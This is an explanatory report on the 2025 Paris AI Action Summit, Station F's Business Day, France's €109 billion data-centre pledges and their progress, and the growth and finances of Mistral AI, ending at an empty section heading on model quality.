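# Station F, Mistral AI and France's ambitions at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

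## What was the AI Action Summit, and what part did Station F play in it?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of state and government met company executives, researchers and campaigners at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall near the Champs-Élysées. On the second day, Station F, a startup campus across the city, hosted the Business Day, the official programme for companies and investors.

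The summit was the third in a series. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there discussed the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed voluntary safety commitments. AI safety here means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone build weapons of mass destruction or people losing control of a system.

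The Paris summit replaced "Safety" in the name with "Action" and widened the agenda. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was only part of the trust theme. The two-day summit took place within a week of events that began with a scientific conference on 6 February and a cultural weekend.

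Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained the change to members of parliament on 5 February. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she wanted to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also had an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, gave a diplomatic reason on 18 March. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) for that date, she said France had invited countries from all over the world, not only those whose companies build the well-known models.

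### The mood in early 2025

In January, during preparations for the summit, US President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend about $500 billion of private money over four years, much of it on giant data centres. Within days the Chinese startup DeepSeek was drawing attention for a model that apparently matched the American ones at far lower cost. Stargate suggested that the AI race would go to the biggest spender, but DeepSeek's model suggested that a latecomer such as France could still catch up cheaply.

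Stargate and DeepSeek both came up at the hearing of 5 February. Christelle D'Intorni, a right-wing deputy, asked whether France could hope to attract investment on Stargate's scale. Bouverot pointed instead to DeepSeek as evidence that open source, where developers publish their models for others to use and adapt, offered newcomers a cheaper and more agile route, which she said French developers had already taken. Benoît Tabaka of Google France was more cautious, saying that DeepSeek's stated costs were probably too low.

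In her review of the year, *STATION F 2025*, Station F's director Roxanne Varza (2025) wrote that Europe "was wondering if it had missed something" in the weeks before the summit, and that the event and its investment announcements improved the mood. Varza had helped organise the summit, so she was not a neutral observer, but the deputies' questions reflect similar anxiety.

### Station F and its owner

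Station F occupies the Halle Freyssinet, a 1920s railway hall near the Gare d'Austerlitz. The telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel bought it in 2013 to house a thousand startups. According to Yeddou, in *The Campus*, François Hollande, then president, asked Niel whether France had a thousand startups. Niel did not know, but 11,000 applications arrived in the first year. The campus opened on 29 June 2017. Macron, newly elected, ended his speech there with the words "Entrepreneur is the new France," and he has kept coming back since.

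The campus has about 3,000 desks and some thirty support programmes, most of them run by large companies and universities. Founders apply to a programme, get desks and advice, and are supposed to move on; Varza designed the campus for companies with fewer than fifteen employees. Microsoft's programme, for example, takes fifteen startups for four months and gives each of them $350,000 of credit on Azure, the company's cloud service. Microsoft takes no shares in return, but it gains customers before they have settled on a supplier.

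Before the summit, *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F* (Varza, 2025) listed Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and TikTok among Station F's partners. These companies use their offices on the campus to reach young companies. Google had about 2,000 employees in France at the time, most of them in another part of Paris.

Niel, who welcomed founders to the Business Day, had interests in French AI beyond Station F. He is the founder and main shareholder of Iliad, the parent company of the internet provider Free (École Polytechnique, 2024). In November 2023 he helped to launch Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris that publishes its research openly. Iliad and the shipping group CMA CGM each promised €100 million towards Kyutai's €300 million budget (Patel, 2023), and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt added an undisclosed sum. Niel had also invested in the model developer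 Mistral AI (Prakash, 2025). Iliad was among the companies that pledged money at the summit.

Mistral did not start at Station F, despite those ties and the Mistral logo now on display in the hall. The link with Niel goes back to the summer of 2022, when the insurance entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve pitched him a two-page plan for a state-backed AI non-profit. The group that formed around the idea dropped the non-profit part and launched Mistral in early 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that Mistral's office was near the Canal Saint-Martin, in space leased from Samuelian-Werve's company Alan. BODACC's official notice *Annonce n° 1957* (2026) lists one of Mistral's computing subsidiaries in the rue des Halles, also in central Paris. Mistral became a Station F partner only on 29 January 2026, almost a year after the summit, when STATION F (2026) announced that the company's teams would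 run workshops and sessions for startups on campus.

The campus has a better claim to Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models, though it slightly overstates that claim. STATION F (2026), announcing a partnership with OpenAI, wrote that Hugging Face "was founded at STATION F". But according to Yeddou, the founders first worked above a ramen restaurant and moved to the campus in 2017 through Microsoft's programme.

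### The Business Day

Varza ran the venue and was also the summit's thematic envoy for innovation and culture, involved in the planning from the beginning. Four days before the event, she wrote that the 2023 discussion at Bletchley had centred on limiting the threat from AI and its "existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival. Paris would go on exploring the risks but would also "highlight the opportunities". Her description is accurate for the day she hosted but debatable for the whole summit, since governments also negotiated over trust and governance at the Grand Palais.

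Varza named five organisers: Bpifrance, the public investment bank; France Digitale, which represents startups and their investors; Numeum, the trade body for digital companies; La French Tech, the government's startup programme; and Station F. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* lists only Bpifrance, France Digitale, Numeum and Station F as organisers, with the economy ministry supporting them through its French Tech office. The same press release set out four strands for the day. Companies would show working uses of AI on stands and on stage, speakers would discuss what AI meant for each industry, public and private investors would discuss financing, and startups would meet potential customers and backers, with contracts as the stated goal.

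Entry required an invitation separate from those for the rest of the summit. France Digitale's *Business Day* advertised more than 2,000 participants. *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (Walt, 2025) reports that about 4,000 came and calls it the biggest event of the week. Roughly 4,000 people pass through Station F on an average day, so the guest list was more unusual than the attendance.

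Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wore the red rooster of La French Tech on his lapel and praised French engineers and French energy from the stage. Between appearances, Yeddou writes, he used the campus's soundproof booths to take calls from the United States, where Elon Musk had just offered about $100 billion for OpenAI. The French Tech Journal's *AI Summit For Action Day 2* describes four stages and several dozen panels. Benoît Cœuré, the head of France's competition authority, warned of monopolies in AI, and speakers in one discussion put the use of AI in sectors such as manufacturing and logistics below 10%. Google ran masterclasses in its campus space, and the French cloud company OVHcloud had ten startups pitch in the morning. Project leaders presented results from 35 "AI Convergence" challenges, which the state had launched only the previous November, according to the French government's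 *France 2030* (2025).

Some exhibitors praised the day. Raphael Frisch, whose company HawAI.Tech makes AI for drones, said it let him meet partners and explore new business, and Robert Marino of the drug-discovery company Qubit Pharmaceuticals said much the same. *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) quotes both men as clients of its publisher, the state export agency Business France.

In the evening, Station F hosted a party with OpenAI, Hugging Face and the French AI startup H Company, with support from the American chipmaker AMD and the German software group SAP. Varza had advertised it as a "BIG, FAT PARTY", and Walt called it a rave. It also required an invitation, though AMD had set aside fifty places for anyone who read to the end of Varza's post.

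### Macron's speech and the founders' complaints

Macron came over from the Grand Palais to a welcoming crowd. Behind him stood Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and other heads of French technology companies. "French acceleration, European awakening – here we are!" he told the crowd. His main argument was that if the only champions are American and Chinese, Europe might have "the best rules in the world, but we won't have anything to ...", as Rose reported in *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit*.

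Taken literally, this is wrong. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI in the Union wherever they are based, and US Vice President JD Vance had criticized the EU in Paris that same day for trying to rein in American companies. The argument works better as a point about leverage. A regulator can fine a foreign supplier or ban it, but if there is no European alternative, a ban leaves Europeans without the product. Macron seems to have meant something like this, since he began by saying that he wanted "our children to be able to choose". Entrepreneurs at Station F held a similar but gloomier view, and told Rose that the countries with the biggest AI companies would end up deciding the rules.

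Macron changed his emphasis for other audiences. At the plenary session that day, shortly after Vance spoke, he insisted on a "need for rules", the Oman Observer reported. At the Grand Palais the evening before, he had said that Europe must "resynchronise with the rest of the world" and had promised data centres simplified procedures like those that sped up the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, according to the Gulf Times. These positions are compatible, since one can want fewer rules and faster permits but still want some rules. The founders mainly heard the part about industry, and several liked it. "Let's create first, then regulate," said Jules Caron of the software company Scality.

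Some founders had more pressing concerns than regulation. Rudy Lellouche had a stand at Station F for Aive, a video company with 25 employees, and a fifth of his clients were already in the United States. "Contracts are signed much faster in the US," he told Rose. He also struggled to work out what help the French state offered. Lighter rules would do little about either problem. Contracts are slow because of how European companies and public bodies buy. Ludovic Granger, whose sales-software startup LeadBay went through Station F, said in early 2026 that three-quarters of its sign-ups were American companies, which bought far more quickly. Maddyness (2026) reported that the head of the cybersecurity startup AnozrWay was still regretting weak public procurement in June 2026. State support reaches more startups than Lellouche's experience suggests, since nearly half of those on the campus were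 using public funding through Bpifrance by the end of 2025.

The shortage of capital came up throughout the summit. "We are lacking the capitalistic firepower," Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the Paris startup PRISM Eval, told Walt. At the Business Day, Bernhard Kluttig, of Germany's economy ministry, listed startup funding among the problems to solve. Station F's companies raised a record €1.5 billion in 2025, but Varza counted 136 funding rounds in that total, an average of about €11 million each. Tabaka had told the deputies that a company developing its own AI models must raise tens or even hundreds of millions, largely to pay for computing. The typical round on campus pays for a product built on somebody else's model. Varza (2026) reported in *STATION F after 9 years and 9000+ startups* that by June 2026 more than 90% of the campus's companies were using models from the American developer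 Anthropic.

Station F benefited from the summit as a venue for publicity and networking. Varza credits the event with helping to establish the campus as a leading AI community in Europe, and OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind all became partners there in the first half of 2026. But the event did not become a regular one at Station F. The consultancy Artefact held what it calls the summit's "business-focused continuation" at the Grand Palais in November 2025. The summit's largest investments did not depend on the campus either. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI on television on 9 February, two days before the Business Day. Le Monde's headline that day, reproduced in a press review on Netboard, described him as measuring himself against the United States. Most of the money was for data centres rather than for companies with 25 employees and a stand at the event.

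## What made up the €109 billion, and how much of it has been built?

The €109 billion that Macron announced combined separate pledges, mostly from foreign companies and mostly for data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models. At the Grand Palais on 10 February 2025, he described it as private investment, foreign and French, that would arrive over "the years to come" (transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron, 2025).

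A pledge here is an announced intention to invest, which may lack a contract, financing or a building permit. Some pledges were firmer than others. Equinix, an American data centre operator, was enlarging a network it already ran in France. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, had only a memorandum of understanding with the government. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* describes Fluidstack's planned site, which would have about 500,000 AI chips and up to a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, and open in 2026.

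### Adding up the pledges

The table below reconstructs most of the total from press reports published that week. It starts with the list Stargardter compiled for Reuters and adds the French presidency's estimate for the Emirati project, from Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). Bpifrance's share comes from McKay's *France Announces €109 Billion AI Investment Package to Compete with US*, and Iliad's from Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*.

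| Investor | Pledge, € billion | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 30–50 | AI campus of up to 1 GW |
| Brookfield (Canada) | 20 | Data centres and other AI infrastructure |
| Bpifrance (French state bank) | 10 | AI investments |
| Fluidstack (UK) | 10 | First phase of a computing centre of up to 1 GW |
| Amazon (US) | 6 | Cloud infrastructure, by 2031 |
| Digital Realty (US) | up to 6 | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
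| Apollo (US) | about 4.8 ($5 billion) | Energy for AI |
| Iliad (France) | 3 | AI infrastructure |
| Equinix (US) | 0.6 | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |
| **Total** | **about 90–110** | |

This table is a reconstruction, not the government's own calculation. The official press kit was Business France's *Make France an AI powerhouse* (2025). Digital Watch's summary, published under the same title, includes seven of the table's nine investors, plus the cloud company evroc, which the table leaves out. With the Emirates at €50 billion, the table's total slightly exceeds €109 billion even without evroc or any smaller investors, so the government must have used a lower figure somewhere, most likely for the Emirates.

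Macron described the investment as private, but Bpifrance is state-owned. The bank also holds a minority stake in the Emirati-led campus, so some of its money may be counted twice in the table. Not all the money was new. Amazon had announced more than €1.2 billion of its €6 billion in May 2024 at Choose France, Macron's annual meeting to attract foreign investors. The possible double counting and Amazon's earlier announcement are both small compared with the €20 billion gap between the low and high estimates for the Emirates. On either estimate, Bpifrance and Iliad, the two French investors in the table, account for about an eighth of the total.

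### The comparison with Stargate

Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) presented the €109 billion as Europe's "Stargate", a reference to the $500 billion American plan. Macron encouraged the comparison, telling investors that the French total was "at the right scale" and "exactly the same if we compare France to the US, as a market".

The figures support Macron's comparison with the $500 billion Stargate project. At the exchange rate of the day, €109 billion was $112 billion. France has about 68 million people and the United States about 340 million, so a French Stargate in proportion to population would cost $100 billion. The think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) puts the French economy at about 10% of the American one, so a French Stargate in proportion to economic output would cost $50 billion, less than half of what Macron announced.

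The French pledges compare less well with Stargate on an annual basis. Stargate's four-year schedule works out to $125 billion a year, whereas Amazon's French plan runs to 2031. If the French pledges as a whole take six years, they come to about $19 billion a year, or 15% of Stargate's pace. That percentage is still higher than the ratio of French to US economic output, but lower than the ratio of their populations.

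The comparison also sets all the large pledges in France against a single American project, though other companies in the United States were building on a similar scale. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques used a better measure, computing power. It wanted France to have at least a tenth of American AI capacity, or 5 to 6 GW, by 2028. The initial plans for the Emirati, Fluidstack and Brookfield projects, the largest in the table, totalled about 2.5 GW.

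### Cheap power and slow permits

France's main attraction was electricity. Most of its power is nuclear, which is low in carbon, and Macron said the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He answered Donald Trump's slogan for American oil and gas, "drill, baby, drill", with "plug, baby, plug". A one-gigawatt data centre running at full capacity uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, so the exports would supply about ten of them. This estimate is generous, because a country with a surplus over the year may not have spare power on a cold January evening.

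Macron also offered land and faster permits. The state had identified 35 sites for data centres, and the state-owned power company EDF had found four on its own land with 2 GW of power available in total. Under his "Notre-Dame approach" to permits, the government would set a deadline, cut procedures and put somebody in charge.

Officials give each large investor a single contact who helps with the paperwork. Investors told the Financial Times that this had sped up their projects (*France's €110bn AI boom tests Emmanuel Macron's tech ambitions*). The best sites are former industrial land with an existing high-voltage connection. Laurent Bataille of the equipment maker Schneider Electric said reusing such a connection greatly shortens procedures that can otherwise take almost a decade.

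Other sites still face the old delays. The Japanese operator Telehouse announced in 2024 that it would spend €1 billion to expand its French network from four sites to eight, but by June 2026 the expansion was about two years behind schedule. Sami Slim, who heads Telehouse in France, said, "Nuclear energy production is plentiful but not everything has an easy grid connection," and put the wait for a connection at up to eight years. New lines have to cross roads, farmland and housing, and the Paris region is running short of both land and grid capacity.

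Parliament has tried to help with a law, passed in spring 2026, that lets the state treat data centres as projects of major national interest. According to *Who really benefits from the data center boom in France?* (Lahaye, 2026), this allows developers to bypass environmental and planning rules. A developer working in France expected the law to reduce the number of legal appeals. The Notre-Dame method has a weaker legal basis because it depends on the interest of the president's office, and Macron cannot stand again in 2027.

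### How much was "secured"

Ten months after the summit, the newspaper La Tribune reported that the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion. Lahaye repeats the figure without defining "secured", and later events suggest the term was used loosely. At most, it can have meant that investors had allocated their money to particular projects and still intended to go ahead. It cannot have meant that the money had been spent, or even that the projects had permission to build, because the Emirati campus, the largest item, did not get its building permit until eight months later.

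In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had dropped its €10 billion data centre at Bosquel, in northern France. According to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion*, the company also withdrew from a project south of Paris with Mistral and the developer Eclairion. The local authorities reopened Bosquel to other bidders but had not yet chosen one.

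Bosquel failed even though the grid operator RTE had put it on the list for faster connection and Macron had personally promoted the deal. Fluidstack had found bigger customers in the United States, including Anthropic, which signed a $50 billion agreement for data centres in New York and Texas. France could offer power and land, but it had no AI developer with orders of that size.

Brookfield, by contrast, raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion in June 2026. The original pledge included up to €15 billion for data centres that its French subsidiary Data4 would build, with the rest for uses such as energy generation, according to Capacity Media's *Brookfield pledges €20bn to energise France's AI infrastructure ambitions*. Oladimeji (2026), in *Brookfield Increases French Data Center Investment by €10 Billion*, places its two new campuses at Cambrai and Escaudain, both in northern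 France. On paper, the increase exactly replaces Fluidstack's money, but Brookfield did not expect its first power until 2029, even on a fast-track site at a former steelworks.

Schneider Electric estimated that France had about 1.5 GW of data centres of all kinds at the end of 2025. An industry representative told an Assemblée nationale hearing that France had only just overtaken the Netherlands, which has a quarter of its population. The representative also said that shared data centres, which rent space to many customers, were growing by a little over 10% a year. That was far too slow for the plans Macron was announcing by then.

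### The second €110 billion

In early June 2026, around that year's Choose France meeting, investors announced new AI and data centre projects totalling more than €110 billion, according to the Financial Times. Most of this money is separate from the €109 billion announced in 2025, although the totals are similar. The Japanese group SoftBank, one of Stargate's backers, accounts for up to €75 billion of the new total. Oladimeji gives €93 billion for the 71 announcements at the meeting itself, across all sectors, so the Financial Times figure probably includes deals announced outside it.

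The two totals overlap, so they can't simply be added. Brookfield's €30 billion includes the €20 billion from 2025. The partners in the Emirati campus also appear in both years, the second time with plans for another site worth about €7.5 billion.

SoftBank wants to have a €45 billion first phase running at three sites by 2031. It has disclosed little about how it will pay, and people in the industry told the Financial Times that developers often announce large projects years before they have the financing. Together, the 2026 projects would add about 10 GW of capacity, nearly seven times what France had. At 10% growth a year, adding that much would take about two decades.

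RTE seems to be planning for much less. Lahaye reports that RTE expects data centres to use 4% of French electricity by 2035, which works out at around 2 GW of continuous demand. RTE expects either many of the projects to fail or the finished ones to run well below capacity.

### Fouju

The Emirati pledge became Campus IA, a joint venture of the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia. The site is in Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. Its planned capacity has grown from a maximum of 1 GW to about 1.4 GW, at a cost of around €50 billion. The public-consultation body CNDP (2026) describes a dozen data centres on about 70 hectares, connected to two 400-kilovolt lines.

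The Campus IA project has moved quickly by French standards. *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, lists the fast-track grid contract in January 2026, a month-long public inquiry in the spring, the environmental permits on 29 July and the building permit on 28 August. Work began in September, nineteen months after Macron and the Emirati president announced their partnership. The first three data centres should open in early 2028.

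Most of the spending is still to come. The construction group Eiffage won a contract for the Campus AI site's substation and shared infrastructure. *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site* (Pattanaik, 2026) values the contract at over €120 million, about a quarter of one per cent of the site's planned cost.

The regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary" and estimated its consumption at around 850 MW, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre* gives a higher estimate of up to 10.5 terawatt-hours a year, which would make the campus the largest electricity user in France, ahead of the rail network. Actual use could be far lower. RTE said that data centres connected in the previous two or three years were drawing only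 about 20% of the capacity they had requested. However, some of those centres may not be full yet, and AI chips tend to run closer to full load than ordinary servers.

The authority also raised the 613 backup generators, possible leaks of long-lasting pollutants from the cooling systems, and waste heat that the operators would only partly recover. Environmental groups cited all three points in a legal action in August.

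Residents of Fouju are divided over the campus. Giuliano Del Negro, aged 68, moved to the village for the quiet and fears years of construction work and new blocks of flats. A neighbour who gave his name only as Laurent said the campus would "generate money and jobs". It would create only 300 to 500 jobs, with at least €100 million of investment for each. The village has an annual budget of €650,000, nearly all of which goes on running costs, and the mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, expects the site to bring in millions a year in tax. He wants to spend it on pavements, the school and help for people at home. He also points out that the data centres will stand 2.8 km from the village, and that other plans for the land would have brought more traffic.

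About a hundred people held a protest picnic in May. Jean-François Dupont, who heads the local environmental group FNE 77, told AFP that he accepted the need for data centres, "but not monsters like this one". Stéphane Raison, who runs EDF's own programme, said that EDF avoids farmland because opposition from residents delays projects. Fouju is on farmland, and the residents' objections are now in court. Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the campaigners, counted five legal challenges on 9 October. Two weeks later Blot, in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*, counted six. In French law a challenge does not by itself suspend a permit, but a judge can order a halt, and lenders often prefer to wait for the ruling.

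Opposition has spread beyond Fouju. The mayor and four councillors of Étrechet, near Châteauroux, resigned in September over Google's plan for its first French data centre, according to eNCA's *European opposition mounts to AI data centre boom* (2026).

### Whose data centres?

The government defends these projects as a matter of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its essential computing without depending on foreign companies or governments. In May 2026 the Green deputy Arnaud Bonnet objected, in a question to the government titled *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*, that some €40 billion of Emirati money was paying for most of the Fouju campus. He accused ministers of selling the country to foreign interests. Maud Bregeon, the energy minister, replied that having data centres in France was itself a major question of sovereignty. She said it was hypocritical to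 refuse them at home while still using them abroad, and promised that no baker would lose power because of the campus.

Bonnet had asked who owns the machines, but she answered by saying where they are. Jean-Louis Thiériot, a conservative deputy, came closer to addressing the objection when he argued that data centres in France protect French and European data from foreign access. Whether they do depends on the tenant, because the Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. A French company that rents space at Fouju gains some protection, but a customer of an American cloud service there gains very little.

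The tenants may well be mostly American. Mistral has reserved up to 200 MW, about a seventh of the planned capacity, but a Bpifrance representative told a parliamentary hearing in July that most of the demand was coming from US companies. The supply chain also depends heavily on American companies. Nvidia designs nearly 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, and Digital Realty is the largest data-centre operator in France. Ophélie Coelho, a researcher at the institute IRIS, told Lahaye that "digital sovereignty" had become a political and marketing buzzword.

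She is right about ownership and chips, but location matters somewhat. The French state taxes these sites and controls their permits and power, and in a crisis it would rather have them in Seine-et-Marne than in Virginia. That gives France bargaining power over foreign suppliers, though it still depends on them. A French parliamentary report went further in July 2026, recommending a moratorium on non-European data centres on the grounds that they could monopolise electricity production.

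Foreign investors could also withdraw by choice, as Fluidstack did. Trump recently threatened "tremendous penalties" against American companies that build data centres abroad. If he carries out the threat, several of the investors in Macron's €109 billion would have to choose between building in France and avoiding the penalties.

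## What did France expect of Mistral AI, and what has the company become?

Mistral AI is a Paris company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. It became known for its open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers set during training, and run the models on their own machines.

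In May 2026, Mensch explained the founders' motives under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), the three had seen an oligopoly forming while they worked for the big American companies, and they wanted to counter it. By giving models away, about fifteen people could loosen the established companies' hold on the market.

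### Why the state backed it

The government wanted a national champion, a company it could promote as France's contender in a strategic industry. Mensch made the economic case to the deputies. He estimated that electricity is only about 10% of the cost of producing an AI model's output, so if Europe supplied just the power, about 90% of the value would go elsewhere and pay for somebody else's research. Like Macron at Station F, he also argued that having domestic suppliers gives a country bargaining power.

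Expectations of Mistral also concerned language and culture. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, the company's public affairs director, told Paris councillors that an American asked who invented aviation will name the Wright brothers, while a French person will name Clément Ader. She argued that a model trained mostly on English text picks up the American answer (Ville de Paris, *Auditions d’acteurs du secteur de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)*, 2024).

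Bpifrance was an early shareholder in Mistral and has since lent it money. Public bodies became customers, including the employment agency France Travail, the state's digital directorate and the armed forces ministry. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and held shares in it.

Cédric O's role drew the most criticism during the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. He and Mistral argued that Europe should regulate uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and leave the underlying models largely alone. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers in place of binding rules. The final law kept binding duties but exempted most open models from part of the paperwork. Mistral was not solely responsible for these developments, since Germany had its own AI company to protect and Macron was already wary of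 the Act.

In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the text of the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because the campaign for lighter rules had relied on the need for a European alternative to companies like Microsoft. In April, Herblin-Stoop acknowledged that the deal had "made a lot of noise" but presented it as one of many, since Mistral wanted to sell through every cloud provider.

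Mistral has kept complaining about the Act while complying with it. In July 2025, Mensch joined other European executives in asking Brussels for a two-year pause. The same month, Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to help developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the Act.

In his 2026 testimony Mensch objected to overlapping rules on data, copyright and AI, and to their enforcement by 27 national authorities. Mistral had five people working on compliance, which he called manageable for a company of 1,000 but frightening for a new founder. He said the main burden was that each EU country has its own labour law, tax system and rules on employee shares. This is a problem with the single market, and weakening the AI Act would not fix it. Mistral does support some regulation. Herblin-Stoop told the same hearing that the company favours a European preference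 in public purchasing and a strict definition of "sovereign" cloud services, both of which would help it against American rivals.

### The summit campaign

By early 2025, Mistral needed help. Its influence had been fading for months, according to Kowatek's *Mistral gets down to business*, a press article republished during the summit. Mistral had raised over $1 billion, compared with OpenAI's roughly $18 billion, and DeepSeek's open models were outperforming Mistral's.

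In the week before the summit, Mistral released its assistant, Le Chat, as a mobile app. On 9 February, in the television interview in which he announced the €109 billion, Macron told viewers to download it "rather than ChatGPT by OpenAI or something else", saying this would help a French champion and create jobs. Within days, Le Chat was the most downloaded iPhone app in France. It ranked 66th in Germany and was outside the top 100 in Spain, Italy and Britain. The contrast suggests that the publicity worked where people had seen it, though the launch of a French app would have made news in France without Macron.

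Le Chat was an odd product to promote. Herblin-Stoop had told the Paris councillors a year earlier that it was more a demonstration than something the company really sold, and Mensch told the deputies in 2026 that Mistral's consumer business was "not significant".

Business customers mattered more. At the summit, John Elkann, chairman of the carmaker Stellantis, announced a broad agreement with Mistral. The two companies were already working together. By the end of 2025, an assistant in Stellantis's mobile app, running on Mistral's models, was to replace the owner's manual, and voice control of the car was to follow later. Macron cited the deal at the Grand Palais when he urged European companies "to buy European". He said Americans, Chinese and Indians prefer a good product made at home, and called that "a good reflex".

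Mensch announced at the summit that Mistral would invest "several billion euros" in a computing cluster in Essonne, south of Paris, to train better models "in just a few months' time". Until then, the company had bought its computing power from others.

### What the support achieved

Revenue is a better measure than downloads. Mistral took in only tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to several people cited in the article Kowatek republished. At the summit, Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of Bpifrance, said he needed the company to make €500 million in 2025. In May 2026, Mensch was aiming for €1 billion by the end of that year.

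There are no public figures showing whether Mistral will reach its revenue target. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its September funding announcement, lists more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, but gives no revenue figure, and the year is not over. Mensch said Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026. Even if the company hits its target, that spending will use up all its revenue, before the costs of sales staff and running models for customers.

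Mistral's sales across Europe are more encouraging. People at the summit doubted that other European countries would bet on a French supplier. By May 2026, Mensch said, about 30% of revenue came from France and 75% from Europe as a whole, so Mistral earned more in the rest of Europe than at home. Some customers, including the bank BNP Paribas and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, are also investors, so their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies with no stake.

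Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies provided 20% of Mistral's software revenue, with French bodies accounting for half of that. The French share is too small to support the claim that Mistral depends on the French state. France has been a more hesitant customer than its president's speeches implied. Mensch told the deputies that Luxembourg, which has since become a shareholder, was deploying Mistral's tools across its central administration, and that nothing on that scale was happening in France.

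State support probably helped Mistral raise money more than it helped its sales. ASML led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 that valued the company at €11.7 billion. A year later, Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion round at a valuation above €21 billion (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Mistral calls it the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. One of the co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has about €5 billion and was set up by the European Commission so that European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026).

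The valuation nearly doubled in twelve months to €21 billion, but that figure includes the €3 billion investors had just put in. Without that money, they valued the business at about €18 billion, roughly 50% more than the year before and 18 times the revenue Mensch hoped for in 2026.

### From models to machines

The Essonne site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, where the French developer Eclairion built the data centre. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for the site, at about $60,000 each. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) lists seven lenders: Bpifrance, five other banks active in France, and Japan's MUFG. The chips would bring the site's computing power to 44 MW. By then Fluidstack, which had been due to install the equipment, was turning to the United States.

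Mensch had spoken of a "few months", but thirteen had passed by the time Mistral signed the loan, and the company did not say how it would phase in the chips. In September 2026, La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reported that thousands of processors had still to be installed across Mistral's projects. Some French capacity was working by the autumn. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said Mistral had trained its newest model on its own 10 MW cluster in France, which has less than a quarter of the capacity it plans at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

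Mistral also has a 25 MW cluster in Sweden and an 80 MW project in France planned for 2027. It has reserved space at Campus IA too, though Mensch described the company's role there as "very minor". His goal is 1 gigawatt by 2029. He told the deputies that a gigawatt takes $50 billion of investment over five years and can bring in about $20 billion a year. At that price, September's record funding round would pay for about 70 MW. The rest would have to come from lenders, who want to see that Mistral has customers before they lend.

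Microsoft's business makes the plan look possible. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique. It will use the machines to develop its own AI and support its cloud services, and the contract calls for thousands more Nvidia chips.

The deal is in tension with Mensch's testimony two months earlier. He had warned that American companies were buying up Europe's spare electricity, and that once they controlled the supply "we have nothing left". Mistral is now selling some of its own supply to one of those companies, Microsoft. But Mensch had also told the deputies that Mistral would gladly pay for more capacity if it had more demand, and that European buyers were slow to commit. A long contract with Microsoft lets Mistral borrow and build now. If European demand arrives later, Mistral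 will own the machines and have the expertise, but Microsoft will have priority access to some of the capacity.

### How good are the models?

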